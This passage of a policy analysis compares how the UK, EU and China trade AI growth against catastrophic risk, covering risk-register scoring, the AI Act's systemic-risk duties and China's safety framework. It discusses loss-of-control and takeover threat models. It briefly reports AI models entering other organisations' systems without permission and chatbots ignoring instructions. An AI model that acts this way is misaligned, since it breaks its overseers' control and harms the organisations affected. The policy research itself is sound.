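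## United Kingdom: a growth plan and a register of national risks

The British government publishes numerical scores for the likelihood and impact of dozens of possible national disasters, including floods, power cuts and nuclear accidents, but not for a loss of control over AI. One reason is that AI strategy and disaster planning belong to different departments with different methods. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) is responsible for the AI Opportunities Action Plan of January 2025, which is mostly about growth. The Cabinet Office, which coordinates emergency planning, is responsible for the National Risk Register. It also worked with the Government Office for Science on a Chronic Risks Analysis of slower dangers, published in July 2025.

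### An asymmetric bet

Matt Clifford, a technology investor, wrote the *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2025) at the UK government's request. He concedes that nobody knows what AI will look like in ten years, but argues that investing too little is a much greater risk than investing too much. If progress slows, Britain still gains from using today's models and from having better computers and more skilled workers. If progress continues, countries with a stake in advanced AI will help decide how it changes science and work, and other countries will have to live with the results. Clifford calls investment an "asymmetric bet" because Britain benefits either way.

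This is a reasonable way to decide whether to buy a supercomputer, since the worst result of buying one too many is wasted money. But Clifford leaves out the case in which progress continues and ends in disaster. That omission matters little for decisions about data centres, because British spending on them hardly changes the chance of a global catastrophe. Safety rules, however, are meant to change that chance, so the bet gives ministers no guidance on how strict to make them.

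On regulation, Clifford wants the government to protect people from "the most significant risks presented by AI" without "blocking the path" to its benefits. He doesn't say which risks these are, how likely they are or whether any would be irreversible. He does quantify the benefits, saying that wider use of AI could add £400 billion to the economy by 2030.

The burden of proof falls mainly on regulators. Clifford recommends that each of them report annually on how it has enabled AI innovation, including how long it takes to issue guidance and decide on licences. He doesn't ask them to report the harms they prevented. If regulators remain too cautious, he suggests a central body with a "higher risk tolerance" that could license trials of AI products, override the rules of individual sectors and accept liability for what goes wrong. Accepting liability works for harms the state can compensate,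 such as a delivery robot injuring a pedestrian, but not for a catastrophe that kills millions.

Clifford names no event that would trigger a halt, but he does call on the government to clarify quickly how it will regulate frontier models. In its same-day response, the UK government promised to consult on a law to address "the critical risks associated with the next generation of the most powerful AI models". Such a law could have defined those risks and specified who may stop a model. The government gave spring 2025 as the delivery date, but the year ended without a bill.

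The plan is still in force, and the OECD's *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2026), an entry in a database of national policies, describes it as the government's central AI strategy as of July 2026. In a progress report for the plan's first anniversary, the UK government counted 38 of the 50 actions as met. A count like this gives a scholarship scheme the same weight as a law on critical risks.

### How the register scores a disaster

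The National Risk Register is the public version of a classified document, the National Security Risk Assessment. The latest edition, the UK government's *National Risk Register 2026* (2026), appeared on 14 July 2026 and contains 87 separate risks and eight linked scenarios. The previous edition, the UK government's *National Risk Register* (2025), explains the method at length, and the UK government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) explains it more briefly.

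Departments and outside experts first agree on a list of risks, and each risk gets an "owner", usually a department. The owner then writes a reasonable worst case, which is the worst plausible version of the event, excluding highly unlikely variations. For a pandemic caused by an unknown pathogen, the current scenario assumes that up to half the population develops symptoms. In an internal note on this stage, released by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024), officials ask for a "challenging yet plausible" scenario and say that some risks have too little evidence to assess.

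The owner next estimates the chance that this particular scenario will happen at least once within five years for accidents and natural hazards, or within two years for attacks. The period for attacks is shorter because hostile groups change their plans and abilities faster. To estimate the chance of an attack, analysts weigh what the attackers intend, what they can do and how vulnerable their targets are.

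Impact has seven dimensions: human welfare, public behaviour, essential services, the economy, the environment, security and international relations. Officials score each from 0 to 5, mostly on effects inside the United Kingdom, and combine the scores. For the 2015 edition they took an average, according to the UK government's *National risk register of civil emergencies chapter 3 methodology*. An average could hide an enormous death toll if the other scores were low. In the 2026 guide, officials say that the most severe consequences drive the overall score, which suits extreme risks better.

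Finally, officials place each risk on a grid of five columns and five rows, and outside experts challenge the results. The 2025 edition gives these bands:

| Score | Chance within the period | Deaths | Economic cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Below 0.2% | 1–8 | Millions of pounds |
| 2 | 0.2–1% | 9–40 | Tens of millions |
| 3 | 1–5% | 41–200 | Hundreds of millions |
| 4 | 5–25% | 201–1,000 | Billions |
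| 5 | Above 25% | More than 1,000 | Tens of billions |

The register answers the question about probability and severity much better than anything in the American AI documents, because it gives each a separate number and outsiders can dispute either one.

### How the grid can hide a catastrophe

Suppose a dam failure would kill 2,000 people and has a 10% chance of happening within five years, while an AI catastrophe would kill 20 million people in Britain and has a 0.1% chance over the same period. Both score 5 for impact on the grid, but the dam failure scores 4 for likelihood and the AI catastrophe scores only 1. Anyone who uses the grid to set priorities will therefore deal with the dam first, even though the expected number of deaths is 200 for the dam failure and 20,000 for the AI catastrophe.

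This happens because the top impact band has no upper limit. Each of the three bands below it covers roughly a fivefold range of deaths. If the scale continued in the same way, a score of 5 would stop at 5,000 deaths, the coronavirus pandemic would score 8, and the death of everyone in the country would score 11. The bottom likelihood band also has no lower limit, so one chance in 600 and one in a billion both score 1. The 2015 edition did have a cutoff, and left out anything with less than a 1 in 20,000 chance over five years, according to the UK government's *National Risk Register of Civil Emergencies chapter 1*.

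A short assessment period also understates a danger that grows over time. The Forecasting Research Institute's rapid-progress forecast rises from 1% by 2030 to 10% by 2100, so a five-year score covers only a tenth of the risk by 2100. The government can rescore the danger in each new edition of the register, but precautions that take fifteen years to build have to start before the score rises.

Before a risk is scored, its owners write a reasonable worst case that leaves out highly unlikely variations. For a fat-tailed risk, those variations may account for most of the expected harm. In the register before the coronavirus pandemic, for example, planners ranked an influenza pandemic among the gravest threats but expected far less harm from other new infections. Lord Arbuthnot, who chaired a House of Lords inquiry into the system, told the chamber in January 2023 that officials had forecast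 up to 100 deaths from a coronavirus outbreak. About 211,000 people had died by then (Parallel Parliament, 2023).

In the register's defence, it is meant to help hospitals, councils and utilities prepare for emergencies, and officials say openly that they don't try to list every risk. They choose a representative set and build capabilities, such as stockpiles and response teams, that would help whatever the cause. This is sensible when the country will still be functioning afterwards. A team that can handle mass casualties from a chemical leak can also handle them from an AI-assisted attack. But no stockpile would restore human control over AI once people had lost it. That risk calls for prevention, and an emergency planning document is a poor place to decide how much to spend on prevention.

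### Where AI appears

The 2025 register includes AI only in a list of chronic risks, not on its grid. Officials define chronic risks as continuous challenges that gradually erode the economy, security or way of life. Their examples for AI are an increase in misinformation and, if the country handles the technology badly, a loss of competitiveness.

The 2026 edition adds seven risks, including interference in democracy and a range of cyber threats. Defence Online (2026) reports that AI is making cyberattacks more sophisticated and more common, and some of the new cyber scenarios could in theory cause mass casualties, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Government Updates UK’s National Risk Register with Cyber Warnings*. But the guide to the register still describes AI as a chronic risk, or as something that makes attacks by people faster and easier. Owners of other risks must now show how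 chronic risks such as AI could worsen theirs, so an AI-designed pathogen could raise the score for a biological attack. The register has no similar entry whose score could reflect the risk of losing control of AI.

Officials treat chronic risks differently. The UK government's *Chronic Risks Analysis* describes 26 of them without scoring any, on the grounds that assessing probability and impact works less well for long-lasting, interconnected problems. Officials instead gathered evidence, held workshops about possible futures and mapped how one risk might worsen another. The entry on AI covers biased decisions, fraud, job losses, disinformation and an arms race between countries. The possibility that frontier AI could help people design biological weapons appears in one line of a diagram. The entry doesn't mention loss of control, and it includes the familiar statement that "Balancing these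 risks and opportunities is crucial."

The analysis also advises organisations running their own workshops to steer participants away from "overly utopian or dystopian perspectives", because the future will most likely be a mixture of good and bad, as the present is. This is good advice for planning around the most likely future, but it discourages discussion of unlikely extremes. A few lines later, the analysis recommends the opposite, an exercise in which nobody may reject an idea as too improbable. The two approaches could produce very different lists of dangers.

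Classifying AI as a chronic risk leaves a gap. AI gets no score on the grid, but an AI takeover could be sudden, so it doesn't fit a category for gradual erosion either. In February 2026 an MP asked whether the next register would include loss-of-control scenarios. Dan Jarvis, a Cabinet Office minister, replied that these were in a separate AI risk register at DSIT, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). So officials have considered the possibility, but Jarvis gave no probability or impact for it, and the department that keeps this register is also in charge of the growth plan. He had given a similar answer about climate tipping points, which can also be irreversible. Parallel Parliament's *Climate Change* (2025) records him saying that the national register covers discrete emergencies likely to occur within two to five years.

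The forecasts suggest roughly where AI would rank if the Cabinet Office scored it. The Forecasting Research Institute's slow-progress probability of 0.08% by 2030 is sixteen times the old minimum for inclusion in the register. If a tenth of Britons died, the toll would be about seven million, which at that probability means about 5,500 expected deaths. Under rapid progress, the figure rises to about 69,000. A pandemic as deadly as the last one, at the 5–25% likelihood in the current register, would mean about 10,000 to 50,000 expected deaths. These estimates are crude, but they put AI in the same range as a pandemic, which officials treat as one of the most serious risks the country faces.

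### What the critics said and what changed

The House of Lords committee that Arbuthnot chaired took evidence from 85 witnesses and read a restricted version of the classified assessment. Its report, *Preparing for Extreme Risks* (2021), concluded that the assessment process "has a bias against low likelihood-high impact risks". The committee also thought that the process missed chronic risks and chains of failure, such as a power cut that stops the water supply, and that scoring likelihood and impact could create "a false sense of confidence" about which risks mattered most. It criticised the secrecy around the assessment because local emergency planners and businesses could not get the information they needed.

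Because nobody can forecast every disaster, the committee mainly recommended that the government put less effort into predicting individual ones and more into general resilience, the ability to withstand and recover from any of them. It also wanted a new independent office, under a chief risk officer, to audit preparations, and it wanted the Treasury to stop discouraging spending on prevention. General resilience is a good answer to uncertainty about which disaster will strike, but like the stockpiles, it depends on the country being able to recover.

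Matt Boyd and Nick Wilson, two New Zealand researchers, make a related criticism of national risk assessments in *Assumptions, Uncertainty, and Catastrophic/Existential Risk* (2023). They took a sample set of risks and varied the time horizon, the discount rate, the choice of scenario and the rule for comparing risks. The ranking depended heavily on these choices, which governments seldom explain or justify. Boyd and Wilson also found that national assessments omit almost all of the largest risks, including threats to human survival. The omitted risks looked far more important than their absence would suggest, even when the researchers discounted future harm substantially and ignored everyone not yet born, assumptions that count against such risks. They propose that governments consult experts and the public on the assumptions before ranking anything. Consultation would force officials to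 defend a five-year horizon, though it would not settle how likely an AI catastrophe is.

The *Government response to Preparing for Extreme Risks* (2022) accepted many of the Lords' recommendations, rejected two and postponed a decision on the independent office. Ministers had already begun reviewing the method, with help from the Royal Academy of Engineering, and several changes followed. The 2023 register was the first to draw directly on the classified assessment, and the government presented it as more open than earlier editions. It also lengthened the period for accidents and natural hazards from two years to five, which the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a think tank, welcomed. Officials now revise individual risks as evidence arrives instead of waiting for a new edition, and they use more varied scenarios, which they present as a lesson from the pandemic.

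The government responded to the complaint about chronic risks with the separate analysis. This gave those risks more attention than a line in the register would have, but it also removed them from the only document with numbers. The complaint about unlikely disasters has had less effect. The highest impact score is still five, and risks with too little evidence are still hard to include.

### The AI Security Institute

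The AI Security Institute, a research body inside DSIT, knows more about dangerous AI models than any other part of the government. The government founded it in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. Its staff test advanced models, some before release, study how to make AI safer and society more resilient, and advise ministers on what they find. According to Parallel Parliament's record, DSIT minister Kanishka Narayan told Parliament in March 2026 that the institute existed to deepen understanding of frontier risks and that it worked with companies and the national security community.

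Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, renamed the Institute in February 2025, a month after the Action Plan. He said it would concentrate on risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and serious crime, and would not work on bias or freedom of speech. The narrower remit is useful for preventing catastrophes because it directs a limited staff towards the largest harms. But the word "security" suggests a human enemy, and a model could escape its developers' control without the involvement of a criminal or hostile state. The Institute has continued to study that danger under its new name.

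The Institute cannot stop or delay a model under this remit. Ministers said when it was founded that it was not a regulator. It depends on developers for early access, and if its staff find a serious danger, they can tell the company and brief ministers. The company then decides whether to fix the model, postpone the release or go ahead.

Clifford values this arrangement and wants any regulation of frontier models to preserve, as a top priority, the "capability, trust and collaboration" that the Institute has built up. Companies might show testers less if a bad result could block a launch. But bank supervisors have that kind of power and still see the accounts, because the law requires banks to show them. In its response to Clifford, the government said it intended to make the Institute a statutory body, one with its own basis in law. That would make it harder for a later minister to close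 or rename the Institute. It would not by itself give the Institute a veto, since Parliament can create a statutory body that only gives advice.

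## European Union: risk as probability combined with severity

The European Union has had a law on the most powerful AI models since August 2024, when the AI Act entered into force. The British government has postponed its own such law, and the US Congress has not passed one. The AI Act binds companies anywhere in the world that sell AI in the EU. Lawmakers set two goals in its opening article, wider use of trustworthy AI and a high level of protection for health, safety and fundamental rights.

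How to trade one goal against the other depends largely on how "risk" is defined. The legal definition, in the European Commission's *Article 3*, combines the probability of a harm with its severity.

### Duties that rise with risk

Lawmakers sorted AI systems into four tiers, mostly by use. They banned a few uses, such as scoring citizens on their social behaviour. High-risk uses, such as screening job applicants or helping to run a power grid, are legal, but the maker must manage the risks, keep records, allow for human oversight and show that the system meets the rules before selling it. Other systems only have to be transparent, so that people know when they are talking to a chatbot. The rest, including spam filters and computer games, have few duties or none, according to *Risk levels*, a guide from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur.

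Lawmakers did most of the weighing of benefits and risks when they drew up these lists, but the Commission must weigh them again if it wants to add a use to the high-risk list. Article 7, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, sets the criteria, which include the size and likelihood of the benefits and how easily people could reverse the outcome. Harm to health, safety or fundamental rights never counts as easily reversible. The American and British AI strategies have no comparable rule on irreversible harm. But the EU rule covers particular uses, such as hiring, while most fears of catastrophe concern general-purpose models.

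### Whether the definition means expected value

The Act's definition of risk amounts to expected harm if "combination" means multiplying probability by severity, which is the usual method according to a review of work on AI and extinction by Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026). A full expected value would also include benefits, which the definition leaves out. Ebers (2024), who questions whether the Act is truly risk-based, lists the lack of a risk-benefit analysis among its shortcomings.

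Multiplication treats very different dangers alike. Suppose a factory system has a 1-in-10 chance of causing an accident that kills 10 people, and a biology model has a one-in-a-million chance of causing an epidemic that kills a million. Both have an expected toll of one death:

0.1 × 10 = 1

0.000001 × 1,000,000 = 1

Suppose a regulator allows 1,000 independent systems of each kind. The factory systems will cause about 100 accidents and 1,000 deaths, and the regulator will notice and tighten the rules. There is a 0.1% chance that one of the biology models will kill a million people, but until that happens they will have a perfect safety record.

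The definition does not specify multiplication, though, so a regulator could give large death tolls extra weight, for example by raising the number of deaths to the power of 1.2 before multiplying by the probability. The factory system would then score about 1.6 and the biology model about 16. The European Parliament's negotiating text, which Digital Policy Alert reproduces, offered more guidance. It also defined a "significant risk", taking into account how intense the effects are, how long they last and whether they reach many people. Negotiators dropped that term from the final list of definitions.

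ERA's *Risk*, a glossary entry from the EU's railway agency, shows that the definition's wording closely resembles that of a 2023 EU regulation on consumer products. Both halves of the definition are usable in product safety because engineers can measure the rate at which thousands of identical toasters fail, but nobody can measure such a rate for an AI takeover. The word "risk" also implies numbers, whereas a breach of someone's fundamental rights calls for a qualitative judgement, a problem that *Operationalizing ‘Risk’ as a Legal and Computational Concept under the EU AI Act* addresses.

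### Systemic risk and the computing threshold

The Act has a separate category for general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of tasks and which other companies build into their products. This category is the clearest legal ground for treating the biology model differently. Under the Act, a systemic risk comes from the capabilities of the most advanced of these models. It must be able to spread at scale and have a significant impact on the EU market, for example through foreseeable harm to public health, security or society as a whole. The definition has no minimum probability, so a one-in-a-million epidemic can qualify. An accident confined to one factory probably would not, because it could not spread at scale.

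The definition also doesn't set a minimum death toll. In an explanatory passage reproduced in Hannes Snellman's *CHAPTER V*, lawmakers mention models that copy themselves and chain reactions that could affect "up to an entire city". Harm on that scale is far short of extinction, although lawmakers give it as an example and not as an upper limit.

The law presumes that a model belongs in this category if its developer used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations to train it, according to the European Commission's *Article 51*. A floating-point operation is one step of arithmetic, such as a multiplication. A computer performing a billion billion of them per second would reach the threshold in about 116 days. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, and it must adjust the threshold when technical progress requires it.

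Computing power therefore triggers the duties, without any estimate of probability or severity. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025) describes the Act as regulating AI systems by their risks but general-purpose models by their capabilities, and Ebers asks whether the rules for these models contradict the risk-based approach. The inconsistency is useful for unprecedented disasters because officials can require precautions without first establishing how likely a catastrophe is, and a developer above the threshold has to argue that its model is an exception. But training methods improve, so a later model may be just as dangerous with less computing power. In July 2025 the threshold covered every frontier model, according to AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (2025), and the threshold was unchanged a year later.

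Developers above the threshold must test their models, including with simulated attacks, and assess and reduce systemic risks. They must also report serious incidents to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. activeMind.legal's *Article 55* lists these duties in less than a page, and a developer could meet them in many ways.

### The Code of Practice, step by step

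The Commission appointed independent experts to work out the details. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) describes a procedure that a company completes before it releases a model. Signing the Code is voluntary, but a company that does not sign must meet its legal duties another way.

The company begins by identifying the systemic risks its model could create. It must always include four: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents; large cyberattacks; harmful manipulation of the public or of powerful people; and loss of control, meaning that people can no longer "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". A signatory cannot leave any of these out for being improbable. Every company that follows the Code has to write scenarios for loss of control, which the US Action Plan does not name and the British register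 does not score.

Next, the company estimates the probability and severity of each risk. It gathers evidence from past incidents, forecasts and expert interviews, tests the model, and works out how the harm could happen. The estimate can be a probability distribution, a label such as "moderate", or a grid entry such as "unlikely" with "high" impact. Labels and grid entries have the same weakness as the British grid, because risks with very different probabilities can be given the same rating.

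The company must then set criteria for acceptable risk. For the four compulsory risks, it defines measurable tiers based on what a model can do, including at least one tier that the model has not reached. For example, it could set one tier for models that explain published biology and a higher one for models that can guide a beginner through making a pathogen. It must also add a safety margin, because testers may not have brought out the model's full abilities and users may find ways around the safeguards.

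If the risks are acceptable, the company may proceed. If they are not, it must withhold, restrict or recall the model as necessary, add safeguards, and reassess the risks. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, the company repeats this process until every identified risk is acceptable. The rule covers development as well as release, so a company might have to stop work on a model it has not yet sold.

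### Who decides what is acceptable

Companies set these criteria themselves, but they must justify them to the AI Office and describe the foreseeable conditions under which the justification would no longer hold. Neither the Act nor the Code sets a maximum probability for any harm. One developer could accept a one-in-a-thousand chance of mass deaths while another accepted no more than one in a million, and both could claim to follow the Code.

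This still differs from an ordinary trade-off, because Samwald and colleagues do not count a model's benefits as a reason to accept its risks. In principle, a model that fails the test stays unreleased however profitable it would be. But the company that would lose the profit also writes the test, which creates a conflict of interest. Outside evaluators reduce this conflict. A signatory must let qualified evaluators examine the model unless it searches and cannot find any, or the model is no riskier than one it has already assessed.

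Article 93 of the Act also lets the Commission request that a developer restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model, and since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine developers that don't comply. Unlike the American documents, the Act therefore gives an authority the power to halt a model. The EU has not publicly specified a test result that would automatically lead to a halt.

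Irreversibility matters mainly when a company identifies systemic risks. Damage that would be permanent or take extraordinary effort to repair is one of six features that count towards calling a risk systemic. Others include how fast the harm would spread and whether a few people could cause a great deal of it. The company does not have to apply a stricter standard to permanent harm when it later decides which risks are acceptable. The deadlines for reporting incidents do reflect irreversibility. Companies have two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, compared with ten days for a death. Samwald and colleagues also suggest releasing a model in stages and not offering it for download at first, which leaves the company able to change course later.

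### Precaution in EU law

The precautionary principle allows or requires action against a serious harm before anyone has established its probability. The EU's treaties make it a basis of environmental policy, and EU courts have extended it to public health. Applying the principle still involves balancing. In guidance issued in 2000, the Commission asked that precautionary measures be proportionate and open to revision, and that officials examine the costs and benefits of acting and of not acting.

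The courts also require some evidence. In 2002, the EU's lower court ruled on the drug company Pfizer's challenge to a ban on an antibiotic in animal feed. It held that authorities could not act on a purely hypothetical risk. They needed scientific support for their concern but did not have to prove that the danger was real, and the court upheld the ban. By that standard, a story about a machine uprising would not justify a restriction. Test results and incidents might, and a court could consider the recent cases in which AI models entered other organisations' systems without permission.

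The precautionary principle does not appear by name in any of the AI Act's articles, but *Risk, Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act* argues that precaution and proportionality together shape the controls that apply before a system reaches the market. The bans and the computing threshold support this reading, since neither requires proof that a particular product has hurt anyone. But the Act is much less strict than the strongest form of precaution, because a developer does not need a licence to release a general-purpose model and makes the first judgement of its safety alone.

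The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (Samwald et al.) invokes the precautionary principle, especially for risks that science cannot yet fully assess. From this it concludes only that companies should extrapolate current trends in research and adoption when they identify systemic risks. This helps with dangers that no model poses yet but the next one might. It does not tell companies what to do about a danger whose probability they cannot estimate, which is a problem for decision theory as much as for law.

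### What the Digital Omnibus changed

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed changes to the AI Act in its *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. The final version, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), has been in force since 27 July 2026. It postponed the rules for high-risk systems but not those for general-purpose models.

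| Rules | Original start | Start after the Omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| Original bans | February 2025 | Unchanged |
| General-purpose models | August 2025, with fines from August 2026 | Unchanged |
| High-risk uses, such as hiring | August 2026 | December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products | August 2027 | August 2028 |
| Ban on AI for sexual images of real people without consent, and for child abuse material | None | December 2026 |

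A practical reason for the delay was that companies were waiting for technical standards that would tell them how to comply. The European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They published the first standard in October 2026, according to European Parliament Research.

Lawmakers present the result as a simplification that lowers costs without reducing protection. They use the language of balance for a smaller change, saying that shorter registration forms for some systems would "strike a better balance". They defend the delay by arguing that missing standards would have raised costs too much to justify the original date. They do not estimate the harm the rules would have prevented during the extra 16 months. If the rules do protect people, a delay must reduce that protection, even if lawmakers were right to accept the loss.

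Some effects of the delay will outlast it, because a high-risk system that reaches the market before the new date stays exempt from most of the rules until its maker significantly changes the design. Public authorities' systems must comply by August 2030, but private ones have no such deadline, so each month of delay adds to the number of systems that may never have to comply.

The changes matter much less for catastrophic risk. In the chapter on general-purpose models, the European Union changed only how the Commission assesses codes of practice. The Commission will publish its view of whether a code is adequate, but can no longer approve one by a formal legal act. A company that follows the Code is still not legally presumed to comply. Only official standards can create that presumption, and by October 2026 the Commission had not requested any for these models. The Omnibus also gave the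 AI Office more authority over systems that a company builds on its own models, including the power to impose daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover.

### Objections from both sides

*A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (Raposo, 2026) argues that the Act overregulates and demands too much of high-risk systems, and that the Omnibus did not fix this. It calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" and says they mostly gave Brussels more time. The missing standards support part of this criticism, since lawmakers had set a date for duties that companies did not yet know how to meet. The criticism is weaker for the rules on systemic risk, which apply only to the few companies that can afford to train models above the threshold.

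Bareis and colleagues have almost the opposite worry, that speculation about extinction distracts from the harm AI is already doing. They point out that Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president, repeated a warning about extinction in a speech to the European Parliament in September 2023. A year later the Commission chose Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist known for such warnings, to chair one of the groups that wrote the Code. Bareis and colleagues would prefer regulators to focus on how AI is built into society, including the power of large technology companies, rather than on the worst imaginable outcome.

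Their evidence is a review of 81 peer-reviewed papers found in a September 2024 search. They describe many bold claims in these papers that have little support, including speculative growth models and calculations of catastrophic tipping points. This is a fair warning to any official citing the papers. But the search predates current AI models, and it left out the test results that AI companies and government institutes publish outside journals. Weak arguments in the literature are also not evidence that European officials neglected present harms, which most of the AI Act addresses.

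The Omnibus gives the worry some support, because lawmakers postponed the rules on hiring and other everyday uses but kept the rules on systemic risk on schedule. But missing standards explain the delay better than fear of extinction does, and the same law added a ban on a harm that people, mostly women and children, already suffer. If the two aims compete, they will probably compete for staff at the AI Office, which supervises the general-purpose models and now more of the systems built on them. In the Omnibus, lawmakers ask the Commission to give the office enough qualified people but do not set a number.

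## China: development and security as joint goals

Chinese officials' standard formula for AI policy is to "coordinate development and security". They present each goal as a condition of the other and seldom describe a trade-off between them. The Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security, so the security goal covers faulty models, foreign cyberattacks and threats to the Communist Party's rule.

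China's leaders treated development and security as joint goals before today's AI existed. When Xi Jinping introduced his concept of national security in 2014, he called development the foundation of security and security the condition for development. The five-year plan for 2021–2025 devoted a part to coordinating the two. Officials then applied the idea to AI, giving both goals equal weight in the generative AI rules that took effect in August 2023 and in the Global AI Governance Initiative, a diplomatic proposal that Xi announced that October.

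### How the formula differs from a trade-off

Suppose a regulator is considering whether to require three months of tests for every frontier model. An official who thinks in trade-offs weighs the growth lost to the delay against the danger removed. Under the Chinese formula, the official can count the tests as a contribution to growth, because a bad accident could set the industry back by years. CAICT's *人工智能安全治理研究报告* (2026), a report on AI safety governance from a state research institute, applies this reasoning to the government's "AI Plus" policy. It compares the spread of AI to a flywheel in which innovation and applications drive each other, and argues that the industry needs a "security core" inside the wheel to develop sustainably.

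Treating development and security as joint goals is correct for an existential catastrophe, since no economy would outlast humanity. It is less helpful when safety slows growth, because it doesn't specify how much of one to give up for the other. Policymakers still have to decide which goal gives way, and they can do so without admitting it. In April 2023, for example, regulators published draft rules that would have made companies guarantee the accuracy of their training data. The final version requires only effective measures to improve it, a concession to development in a text that affirms equal emphasis on both goals. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) concludes that Beijing weighs opportunities more heavily than risks "in both rhetoric and practice".

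### How the Framework grades risk

China's fullest official account of AI dangers is the AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0 of September 2025. It comes from TC260, a standards committee under the internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, and the national computer emergency centre. Specialists from research labs, universities and companies such as Alibaba and Huawei contributed. An official at the emergency centre described the new version as balancing innovation with governance, according to China Daily.

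The Framework is non-binding guidance. SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, from a European project that monitors Chinese standards, lists the Framework's five grades of risk: low, moderate, considerable, major and extremely serious. The grade depends on what people use the system for, how intelligent it is and how widely they use it.

None of these factors is a probability, so the grades, like the EU's computing threshold, don't depend on an estimate of how likely a disaster is. They do depend heavily on how officials combine the factors. If officials average them, a very capable model that a laboratory uses only to automate its own research could get the same grade as a simple homework app with 200 million users. If the highest factor decides, the research model's intelligence alone could put it in the top grade. Sheehan and Singer call the system "relatively high-level",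 and its drafters expect each sector's regulator to adapt it. Ten days after publishing the Framework, TC260 invited organisations to help write a formal grading standard.

A top grade with no upper limit would have the same weakness as the British grid. China's general rules on workplace accidents already have this problem. The highest of their four grades starts at 30 deaths or 100 million yuan of direct losses, so an accident that kills 30 people gets the same grade as one that kills 30 million.

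### Weapons and loss of control

The Framework names catastrophic risks more explicitly than the American and British strategies do. It warns that terrorists could use AI to acquire knowledge about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, and proposes that developers leave sensitive material in these fields out of the training data. It also discusses AI that escapes human control. An appendix on trustworthy AI begins with the principle that people should keep the final say at critical stages. The Framework suggests circuit breakers and "one-click control" for "extreme situations".

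These are sensible precautions for a model that runs on its developer's own computers. They are much less useful for the open-weight models that Chinese companies publish in large numbers, since nobody can recall those. The Framework contains the first authoritative Chinese discussion of the risks of such models, including that criminals will retrain them. Its remedy is to assess more thoroughly how flaws spread from one model to another, which Sheehan and Singer call "unsatisfying". A stricter rule for irreversible harm might require a model to pass specific tests before its developer publishes the weights.

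The Framework also leaves open which observable event would justify using the circuit breaker, partly because the concept of AI "loss of control" is unsettled. Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025) found no established definition of the term in Chinese-language writing. The glossary distinguishes between a system no longer following its rules or people's wishes and people no longer being able to manage the system. Few people would shut down an industry over a chatbot that ignores instructions but still has a working off switch, though it would be out of control in the first sense.

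Some Chinese writers want firmer limits. According to China Daily, Wang Yingchun, a researcher at the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, wrote on the regulator's website that the Framework guards a "bottom line" of national security, social stability and humanity's long-term survival. Wang sets no maximum probability for crossing this line and puts social unrest alongside extinction. *从二阶防控到四阶规避* (Weng, 2025), an article from the Central Party School by a doctoral researcher, goes further. It starts from the idea of an AI "Chernobyl" and argues for safety thresholds, worst-case planning, backup systems, and measures to stop one generation passing AI risks on to the next. This comes close to a separate standard for lasting harm, but it is an academic proposal, not official policy.

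### The plans for growth

The documents with more influence over spending discuss catastrophe much less. In its AI Plus policy of August 2025, the State Council, China's cabinet, set adoption targets for AI agents and smart devices of more than 70% by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030. The passage on safety mentions opaque models, hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact) and discrimination, and calls for monitoring, early warning and emergency response, but it sets no numerical targets for risk.

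The Communist Party's October 2025 proposals for the 15th Five-Year Plan (2026–2030) likewise call for China to seize the "commanding heights" of AI applications and to improve AI laws, policies and ethical guidelines. They also list AI with biology and nuclear technology among the fields where the country must strengthen its national security. The proposals give officials a reason to prepare for serious harm, but they include no estimate of its probability or size and no condition for stopping a project.

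The Global AI Governance Action Plan, which the Chinese government proposed to other countries in July 2025, calls for risk tests, tiered management and shared information about threats. These measures could all help prevent a catastrophe, but the plan doesn't identify one, and no government has to carry it out.

### What companies must do

China's binding rules on AI are strict, but they mainly govern content. Before a company offers the public a chatbot that could influence opinion, it must pass a security assessment and register its algorithm with the Cyberspace Administration. Under TC260's 2024 technical requirements, which became the basis for a national standard, the company needs a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, and at least 90% of the sampled answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of the questions it should refuse. Most of the listed harms concern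 politics, discrimination, business misconduct and personal rights.

For speech, China places the burden of proof on the company, which must show that its chatbot is acceptable before launch. Regulators can suspend the service if it breaks the rules. American companies face no comparable requirements for any kind of risk. But China's rules exempt research that a company does not offer to the public, so a laboratory can train a dangerous model and use it internally without registering it, even though a loss of control could start inside the laboratory.

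Sheehan and Singer describe control of politically sensitive content as the main reason for China's binding AI rules, with privacy, discrimination and jobs as secondary concerns. Regulators could use the same system to address catastrophic risks by adding, for example, a compulsory test of whether a model helps an amateur make a pathogen. That would be a much smaller step than creating a licensing system from scratch.

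On 16 October 2026, the commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft covers deploying restricted models abroad but not using them through a website or app. The draft exempts technology that is already public. Exporters must register in advance until the final list takes effect, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026). The ministry said one of its aims was to prevent misuse. The controls could stop some people abroad from obtaining a dangerous system, but they don't affect whether a Chinese company builds it or uses it in China.

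### Talks with the United States

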